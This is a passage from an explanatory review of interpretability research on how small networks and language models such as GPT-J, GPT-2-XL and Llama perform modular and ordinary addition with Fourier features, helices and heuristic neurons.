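2. Compute α = |*x*| − |*y*| and β = (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2.
3. Give each candidate answer *c* the score α cos(*wc*) + β sin(*wc*).

The second step works because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for every angle *t*. For 1 and 3, the midpoint is (0.43, 0.75), which gives α = −0.32 and β = 0.61. The point (α, β) lies at an angle of 117°, and the nearest number is 4.

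The score for each candidate is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as *a* and *b* get further apart on the circle. The second factor is the Clock's score.

This extra factor is the Pizza algorithm's weakness. On the clock face, 0 and 6 are opposite each other, and so are 1 and 7. The two pairs have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre, where every candidate scores zero. If the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with modulus 59 the factor can still be as low as 0.03, which leaves the right answer barely ahead of the others.

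Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of their network, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%. The network also had three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the first three. Numbers that are opposite on the original circle land together on the doubled one, and their midpoint there points directly away from the answer, so the network only has to flip its sign. With all six circles, it got every sum right. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 99.7% without the weaker circles, so it is unclear how much they contribute.)

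### How ReLU neurons double an angle

The worked version needs eight ReLU neurons for each circle. Trained networks use more, and one that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 for a single circle. Yip and colleagues' description of the layer as numerical integration explains what the extra neurons do.

The input to a neuron with phase φ, cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ), equals 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ). With the doubled phase in the output weights and a neuron for every φ around the circle, the combined output would be

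∫ ReLU(2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right-hand side is exactly the Pizza's score. The worked version uses eight neurons with phases 45° apart, and eight rectangles are too few to approximate the area under the curve closely, so its answer came out at 117° instead of 120°.

Adding neurons can't remove the extra factor, because it arises before the ReLU. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of waves that treats *a* and *b* alike equals cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) times something that depends only on *a* + *b*. So if a network adds the two vectors first, each neuron at that frequency gets almost no signal when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle.

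The network that He and colleagues studied also adds the vectors first, and the same factor explains its false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*. If the neurons square their inputs, the factor is squared as well, and multiplying it out gives

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*))

The last two terms are the false peaks.

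### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. Their first test measured how similar the gradients with respect to *a* and *b* are. For a given pair and candidate answer, the gradient with respect to *a* is the direction in which a small change to the vector for *a* raises the candidate's logit fastest. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the two positions, so changing *a* has the same effect as changing *b*. The Clock algorithm multiplies the positions, so the effect of changing *a* depends on where *b* is. The average similarity was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

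This is good evidence that the network with constant attention isn't a Clock, but weaker evidence that it is a Pizza. With constant attention, the MLP receives little except the sum of the two vectors, so almost any method would give similar gradients.

A better test uses the logits of the correct answers. For the correct answer, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) is 1, so the Pizza's logit depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, while the Clock's shouldn't depend on it at all. Zhong and colleagues took pairs with the same difference, measured how much their correct logits varied, and divided by the variation over all pairs. A result of 0 means the difference between *a* and *b* completely determines the logit. The result was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

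They also isolated single circles in the network with constant attention and compared its logits with the two formulas. For each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas differ only by the extra factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% doesn't mean that the network is three-quarters Clock. In a complete network, the doubled circles partly cancel the effect of the factor, which may be why Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted whole Pizza networks so well.

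To see what determines the method, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention:

attention used = *r* × (ordinary attention) + (1 − *r*) × (constant attention)

They call *r* the attention rate. One-layer transformers of width 128 mostly became Pizzas at low rates and Clocks at high ones, with a clear switch in between. The switch came at a higher rate in wider networks, and they suggest this is because extra width makes the MLP more capable, while an attention weight is still a single number. After several attempts, they found a Pizza in a network with fully ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, so ordinary attention makes the Clock more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

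Some networks between the two extremes may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The comparison also leaves out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12% among those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. However, the test for circularity requires each of the embedding's four strongest directions to be almost exactly a single wave, so a network that used waves but mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail it.

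### From clock faces to permutations

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, meaning a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order in which they are combined matters.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate *c*, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are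 rotations and the total is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the Clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer that combined rearrangements of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing everything else from the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. Other networks used different representations and learned them in a different order. The researchers concluded that networks use circuits from the same family, but that the random starting weights and other details determine which ones a particular network uses.

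Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, one set of cosets sorts rearrangements by where they move the object in place 5.

In their example, a neuron helps check whether the object that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves this object to some place *j*. The second must then move whatever is in place *j* to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers:

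| Place | Number if the first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 here | Number if the second moves an object from here to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The numbers cancel only if the places match. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative, and ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, so one neuron detects only some of the mismatches. A second neuron with the opposite signs detects the rest. Together they compute an absolute value, as the neurons in the Pizza algorithm do. There are 25 pairs of a starting place and a final place, and knowing which pairs occur in a rearrangement is enough to identify it among the 120 possibilities.

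Evidence from the logits can't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a network had a perfect detector for each of the 25 combinations and gave them all equal weight. Each candidate's score would then be the number of objects it puts in the right place. This number is always one more than the total that the standard representation gives, so the network's logits would match Chughtai and colleagues' prediction even though it never multiplied a matrix. Evidence from the embeddings can't distinguish the accounts either, because a rule about where one object goes is a combination of entries in the standard matrices plus a constant.

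The neurons are more informative. A neuron that reads an arbitrary mixture of entries in the standard matrices would take many different values, but Stander and colleagues found only a few, one for each coset. Their account also explains how ReLU neurons perform the computation. It is therefore the better description of these networks, although the representations still correctly describe the overall pattern in the logits. Stander and colleagues take the disagreement as a warning that it is hard to be confident in an interpretation, even for a network this small.

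### Approximate cosets

When the modulus isn't prime, modular addition also has useful cosets. In arithmetic modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, a number that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 must be 10. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, such a pair of remainders always identifies exactly one number modulo the product of the divisors, provided the divisors have no common factor. A network could therefore find a sum modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then combining the results.

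McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, began with the hypothesis that networks do this and found some support for it. With modulus 66, for instance, networks preferred frequencies that divide 66. A wave with frequency 11 has only six different values, one for each remainder after division by 6. But many networks had only one such frequency, alongside others that didn't divide 66, and neurons with either kind of frequency seemed to behave the same way.

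They therefore defined an approximate coset, a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for one frequency. On Nanda and colleagues' circle for *k* = 14, the neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, so 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 form an approximate coset modulo 113. A neuron at that frequency might fire when the answer is one of these five numbers. When the answer is 17, neurons at other frequencies respond to other sets that contain 17, and 17 is the only number in all the sets. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and argue that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all use it.

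Their argument depends on what they call simple neurons, whose input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency. They fitted such waves to networks with one to four layers, trained under many settings. Replacing first-layer neurons with the fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. In deeper transformers, later layers also contained waves in *a* + *b*.

They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, so that the right answer scores *m*. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δ*m* if

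*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 90% chance of a 10% margin, a modulus of 113 needs six frequencies, a modulus of 1,130 needs eight and a modulus of 113,000 needs eleven. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime.

### Which frequencies a network uses

A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding departs from this pattern by using every available frequency, as He and colleagues found with modulus 23. McCracken and colleagues report that adding either a learned embedding or another hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. This fits Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which learned an embedding and used five of 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number falls. One possibility is that all the neurons read from the same embedding,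 so a frequency that is weak there is weak for every neuron.

He and colleagues also describe how fast one frequency comes to dominate a neuron. When the starting weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron hardly affect each other at first. Each frequency's strength grows at a rate proportional to the cosine of the gap between its output phase and twice its input phase, and the gap closes at a speed proportional to the sine of the gap. A frequency with a 10° gap starts growing at 98% of the rate it would have with no gap, while one with a 150° gap shrinks until the gap falls below 90°. Growth speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so a frequency with an early lead comes to dominate the neuron.

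Each neuron starts from different random weights, so the neurons end up with varied frequencies and, within each frequency, varied phases. He et al. call these frequency diversification and phase symmetry. When they kept the number of neurons the same but restricted the frequencies or bunched the phases together, the right answer's lead over wrong answers shrank.

Their main proofs assume neurons that square their inputs and networks trained on every pair, so the proofs don't predict which frequencies a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied will keep.

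### One map from a torus to a circle

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) and deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Two cosines and two sines describe the two inputs' positions on the circle, and the set of all possible pairs of positions forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Modular addition sends each point of the torus to a point on a circle. They propose that every network approximates this map and that networks differ only in the shapes of their intermediate representations.

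They prove that the shape in the first layer depends on the neurons' phases. If each simple neuron has the same phase for *a* as for *b*, the neurons receive only the sum of the two positions, and the possible sums fill a disc. This disc is the Pizza's set of midpoints, apart from scale. If the phases are independent, the full torus remains.

The disc appeared in both example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, two directions explained over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs at one frequency. An MLP that received the two vectors side by side, instead of added together, kept the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs made each neuron fire most strongly. On a standard measure of distance, the distributions for the two kinds of attention were at most 0.034 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from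 the distribution for the MLP with separate inputs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

The first part of this conclusion has some independent support. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention on problems that mix numbers and variables, such as finding *b* + 19 after reading that *b* is 17. A mechanism similar to an induction head finds the value of each variable, and one MLP does the addition whether the problem contains variables or only numbers. The input to this MLP was almost exactly the sum of two vectors, one for each number. When Exoo and colleagues supplied this sum directly, the MLP and output weights gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. So the MLP can do all of the nonlinear part of addition even in a network with ordinary attention. However, they analysed only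 one training run, and the attention head also had to retrieve variables, which may have limited its role in the arithmetic.

But the claim that the Clock never occurs is too strong. The proof assumes simple neurons, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a second-order wave of the kind the Clock produces. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, two of the four heads supplied products in this way. The gradient test also clearly separated the two kinds of attention, with a distance of 0.775 between them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label this a very strong difference in their table, but write in their text that the two are very close under all metrics. The evidence fits a range of mixtures better than a single method.

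### Whether "the same algorithm" is a finding

Some of these claims that the networks share one algorithm were almost certain to be true. If a network places numbers on a circle and adds them correctly, it computes the map from the torus to the circle, because that map is modular addition. The open questions are which shapes appear between the torus and the circle, and whether attention performs any of the multiplication.

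The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is also partly a matter of definition. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons fire on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem under their definition. The comparison with the original theorem is also loose. In the original, the remainder after division by 7 leaves 13 possible answers modulo 91, and only the remainder after division by 13 determines which is correct. With a prime modulus, each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, and the other frequencies only increase its margin over the wrong answers.

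Other parts of their work are findings that could have turned out differently. First-layer neurons follow simple waves, and the number of frequencies does not grow in proportion to the modulus, although it does in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding. These results hold across architectures, random initializations and moduli, and they don't depend on what the algorithm is called.

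The remaining disagreement is mostly about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the same features in very different ways, which is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found. Most of the networks studied so far probably share one algorithm when described in terms of waves, frequencies and margins, but their individual steps differ, and this affects which mistakes they make. After Zhong and colleagues had isolated one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference, a contrast that could not have been predicted from the shared description alone.

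## Fourier features in language models' arithmetic

Researchers have found periodic number codes in a wide range of language models, and in several of them addition depends on these codes. Unlike the small networks trained only on modular addition, language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Their sums don't wrap around at 113, so they have no obvious need to represent numbers on circles. Researchers disagree about how the models use the codes.

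Most of these studies use models that represent each whole number up to some limit (520 in GPT-2, at least 999 in Llama 3) as a single token. Such a model has to produce the whole sum in one step, so it can't write down the last digit first and carry the one.

### How circles can fix a sum

In the sum 36 + 59 = 95, a Fourier feature with period 10 places each number on a circle according to its last digit, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. With period 2, the same procedure shows that the sum is odd, and with period 5 it shows that the sum is a multiple of 5. With period 100, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

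Suppose the model scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(2π(95 − *c*)/*T*) for each period *T* and adds up the results, as the modular networks do:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
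| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circle with period 100 could pick out 95 from the numbers below 100 on its own, but only if the angle were accurate to within 1.8°. The shorter periods determine the last digit, which rules out the neighbours of 95 and allows an error of up to 18° on the large circle. However, the numbers 10 away from the answer still score almost as high, and 195 scores exactly the same as 95 because 100 is a multiple of all four periods.

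A rough estimate of the sum solves both problems. If the estimate is about 92, then 95 is the only nearby number that ends in 5.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced this same sum in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They drew a graph of how the model's internal features affected one another as it produced the answer. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, summarise the finding as two pathways, one coarse and one fine-grained. The coarse pathway combines the approximate sizes of the two numbers, the fine one combines their last digits, and together they give 95. Each graph describes a single prompt, and the tracing method explains only some prompts satisfactorily, so this result is an example of Haiku adding in this two-part way and doesn't measure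 how often it does so.

### Last digits and rough sizes in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found the same two parts in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

To see how the answer develops, they applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the resulting answer was rarely correct but often within 10 of the correct one. When the model added 15 and 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 favoured numbers with the right remainder after division by 5 and 10. Most of the MLPs also favoured numbers close to the correct answer, 108.

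Each layer contributes a list of 521 values to the logits, one for each number from 0 to 520, and a Fourier transform can split this list into waves. Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Where they removed the waves | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
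|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly work out its remainders. (One sentence in the paper accidentally swaps the roles of fast and slow waves.)

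The split between attention layers and MLPs is clear for slow waves but only partial for fast waves. Removing fast waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points if the attention layers keep theirs, but by about 51 points if the attention layers' fast waves have already been removed. The MLPs must therefore carry much of the same information as the attention layers.

The division also doesn't seem to hold in Llama-3-8B. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) tests three-digit addition. Yan copied the residual stream at the last token of one sum into the same place in a second sum. Up to layer 16, this never changed the second sum's answer to the first's, but from layer 17 onwards it always did. Removing all attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of answers correct, while removing it from layer 17 onwards left almost none correct. (The paper's text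 puts this boundary one layer earlier than its table does.) So the MLPs in the upper half of Llama-3-8B can finish the sum alone, whereas in GPT-2-XL the fast waves in the attention outputs come from layers in the last third of the model. The difference could be due to the models' architectures or to the extra training on sums that only GPT-2-XL had.

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from a random start. It reached 94.44% accuracy but developed no Fourier features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small trained from scratch reached only 53.95%. When they gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings learned from ordinary text therefore already contain something useful for addition.

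The evidence from commercial models is much weaker. All of the errors that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on these sums were multiples of 10, as were 87% of the errors that Google's PaLM-2 made. This fits a model that gets the last digit right more reliably than the approximate size of the answer, but failing to carry a one would also make an answer off by 10.

### Numbers on a helix

A circle can't represent the fact that 90 is larger than 10. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), the proposed number code adds a straight line to the circles. The vector for a number *a* is approximately

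*C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. It describes each number with nine values.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%. Most of the detailed analysis is of GPT-J, because its neurons are simpler.

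To test causation, they ran a sum with a different first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix's prediction for the original one. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the logit of the original answer should rise. It rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector, 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J adds with information in this form, because a helix that merely described the activations would not necessarily have a larger effect than the nine directions of greatest variation.

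They then followed the helix through the later layers at the last token:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

Addition in GPT-J depends mostly on a few of its heads and neurons. Twenty of the 448 heads produced 84% of the effect of all the heads, and with 1% of the neurons the model could still do 80% of the sums it normally gets right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, the model kept about three quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

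They call this procedure the Clock. However, a Pizza network also produces cosines and sines of the sum, so finding a helix for *a* + *b* doesn't show which method produced it. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices. The evidence supports circular codes for the inputs and the answer, but not a particular method of computing the answer.

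The account also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. The helix describes the input numbers in that model, but the helix for *a* + *b* at the last token affects the answer less than in the other two models. The paper suggests that Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals, allow other methods of addition.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the circular account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low did not come mainly from sums that need a carry, so lost carries don't explain them. The final logits repeat most strongly with period 10, so numbers 10 away from the answer have logits nearly as high as the answer's, as in the table for 36 + 59. The logits also slope slightly downwards as numbers get larger, which explains why errors of 10 were more often too low than too high.

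GPT-J does not add numbers using their positions on a line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to its number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error can change the answer, and circles with short periods keep them apart.

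### August plus six

Language models also use circles to represent some things other than numbers. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the vectors for the months form a circle in the right order, as do those for the days of the week. Together with the results from small networks, this suggests that a model could answer "What is six months after August?" by adding angles. August is the eighth of twelve months, so it is at 240°. Six months is half a turn, or 180°. The sum is 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, where February is.

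Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, show that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 8 and 6 to get 14, with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February.

The model was tested on questions about months, days of the week and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with ordinary sums. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the day questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most mistakes came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as in two months after December.

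To find where the model combines the month with the offset, researchers searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that carry each piece of information. They tested these directions by swapping only them between two prompts and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. If the directions for the month come from "six months after October" and the rest comes from "two months after April", the model should answer "December". At the last token, eight directions were enough for months and days, and sixteen for hours and sums. Swaps of the input worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, success for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work instead. The researchers ran the search separately for each kind of question, including ordinary sums, and the results pointed to the same layer every time.

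Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model. But at the last token, where the model does the calculation, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed the sum.

The most convincing evidence comes from swaps between different kinds of question. Inserting the answer directions from "6+8=" into any question about months tended to make the model answer "February". These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of cyclic question, and for months they did about as well as the model does normally. In the other direction, inserting the answer directions from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The search for directions had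 used only one kind of question at a time, so it had not been optimised to make swaps between them work.

The model also produced different numbers for questions with the same final answer. It produced 3 when the month and the offset summed to 3, and 15 when they summed to 15, although both mean March. A model that had only rotated a circle of twelve months would not have distinguished the two, because 3 and 15 are the same point on that circle.

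The swaps also help explain some of the errors. Swaps from questions that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", still gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The extra 100 is another sign of periodic features. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read cosines and sines of the sum from the model's activations on ordinary addition problems, and the probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same cosine and sine at each one. Questions about months, days and hours never involve sums that large, so the model may not need to record the hundreds.

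They then used these probes to change the model's answers. For "four months after March", moving the features from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and the probability generally shifted as intended for all the cyclic questions. But they had to make the features ten times their normal size, which suggests that the model also has other information about the sum.

Finally, they found neurons that write the sum. Only 28 of the neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2%, wrote strongly in the answer directions for ordinary sums. These included all the neurons that did so for months and days, and all but one of those that did so for hours. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new mistakes came when both numbers were large, perhaps because the 28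 exclude neurons with longer periods.

Each neuron fires with one of the six periods and writes in directions with the same period. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 write in various directions, but their combined output points to the position for a remainder of 2. The same happens at the other periods. Two neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

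Neurons in Llama's gated MLP can also multiply two signals, which a plain ReLU neuron can't do. In one of the neurons, one signal responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons use a separate signal for each input in this way on cyclic questions, but none of them do for ordinary sums. The Clock needs products of this kind. But Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons implement its trigonometric identities, and their analysis doesn't cover the conversion from 14 to February.

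A model can represent the months in a circle without using that circle to compute its answer. Rotating the circle and adding in base 10 both give February, so a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. Finding the circle doesn't either, because it shows only that the model could rotate it. Even in the small modular networks, researchers had to intervene on the circles to show that the networks used them. These results come from one model, three cycles and questions that count forwards, so other models may well handle months differently.

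### Where the periods come from

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Fourier transform of number embeddings has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appear in language models that are not transformers, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it. These periods occur in so many models that they seem to need little explanation beyond decimal notation.

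The same peaks appear even without a model, in Fu and colleagues' counts of how often each number occurs in a training corpus, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

A peak doesn't mean that a model can use the remainder, though. Suppose that in some direction the even numbers average 1 and the odd numbers average 0. This produces a peak at period 2. If the values in each group differ from their average by about 0.1, a linear classifier can easily tell odd from even. If they differ by about 50, the groups overlap almost completely and the classifier can do little better than guess. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for a linear classifier to succeed but not sufficient, however large the peak is.

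They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a linear classifier could read remainders from the number embeddings. On their scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect classification.

| Model | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (not a transformer) | 95 | 78 |
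| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | about 0 | about 0 |
| Raw number frequencies | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its groups for different remainders overlapped. It learned to separate them when Fu and colleagues added residual connections like those in a transformer. Word2vec, another classical method, scored 29 for division by 10. Even the transformer stayed near chance for division by 3, 7 or 9.

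The training text matters too. Replacing every number in the text with a random one, while preserving how often each number appeared overall, left the transformer's peaks intact but reduced its score to chance. Swapping numbers between texts, so that they no longer fitted the words around them, lowered the score for division by 10 from 85 to 29. So number frequencies alone can produce the peaks, but models learn usable remainders from the contexts in which numbers appear.

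This is a fair warning against inferring an algorithm from a Fourier plot. Fu and colleagues apply it to the work of Nanda and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, but both of those teams also removed particular waves and measured how much worse the model performed. A meaningless peak would not explain that decline. The classifier is also limited because it tests only the embeddings. A later layer might be able to extract a remainder that no linear classifier can find there.

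Training on sums instead of text can produce the same periods. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into up to three tokens of three digits each. The models therefore had to add modulo 1,000 to produce each token of the answer, and their embeddings learned to encode remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the sums fit in one token, the results varied with the training method and the random initialization, and the scores for encoding these remainders stayed near chance. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL lacked Fourier features when they trained it from scratch. When the numbers were in base 15, the models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The periods therefore depend on how people write numbers, whereas a network that adds modulo 113 can use almost any frequency equally well.

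### Neurons that fire for simple patterns

By contrast, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that a language model has no single method for adding and instead combines many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics".

They studied Llama-3-8B in most detail, with four-token prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their circuit consists of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads, which bring the numbers and the operator to the last token. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, it recovered 96% of the model's performance on average over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They measured performance by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. A linear classifier could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, close to where Yan and Feucht and colleagues place the calculation.

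They then looked at single neurons in the MLPs from that point on. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many fire for a pattern that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others fire when a number is even, when a result leaves a certain remainder or when it contains certain digits. No neuron picks out 158 alone, but more of them support 158 than support other numbers.

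Nikankin and colleagues labeled the neurons systematically by comparing the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts that fit each pattern, and accepting the label if at least 60% matched. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% got at least one label. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the kinds of pattern after looking at the neurons, and 60% is a loose match.

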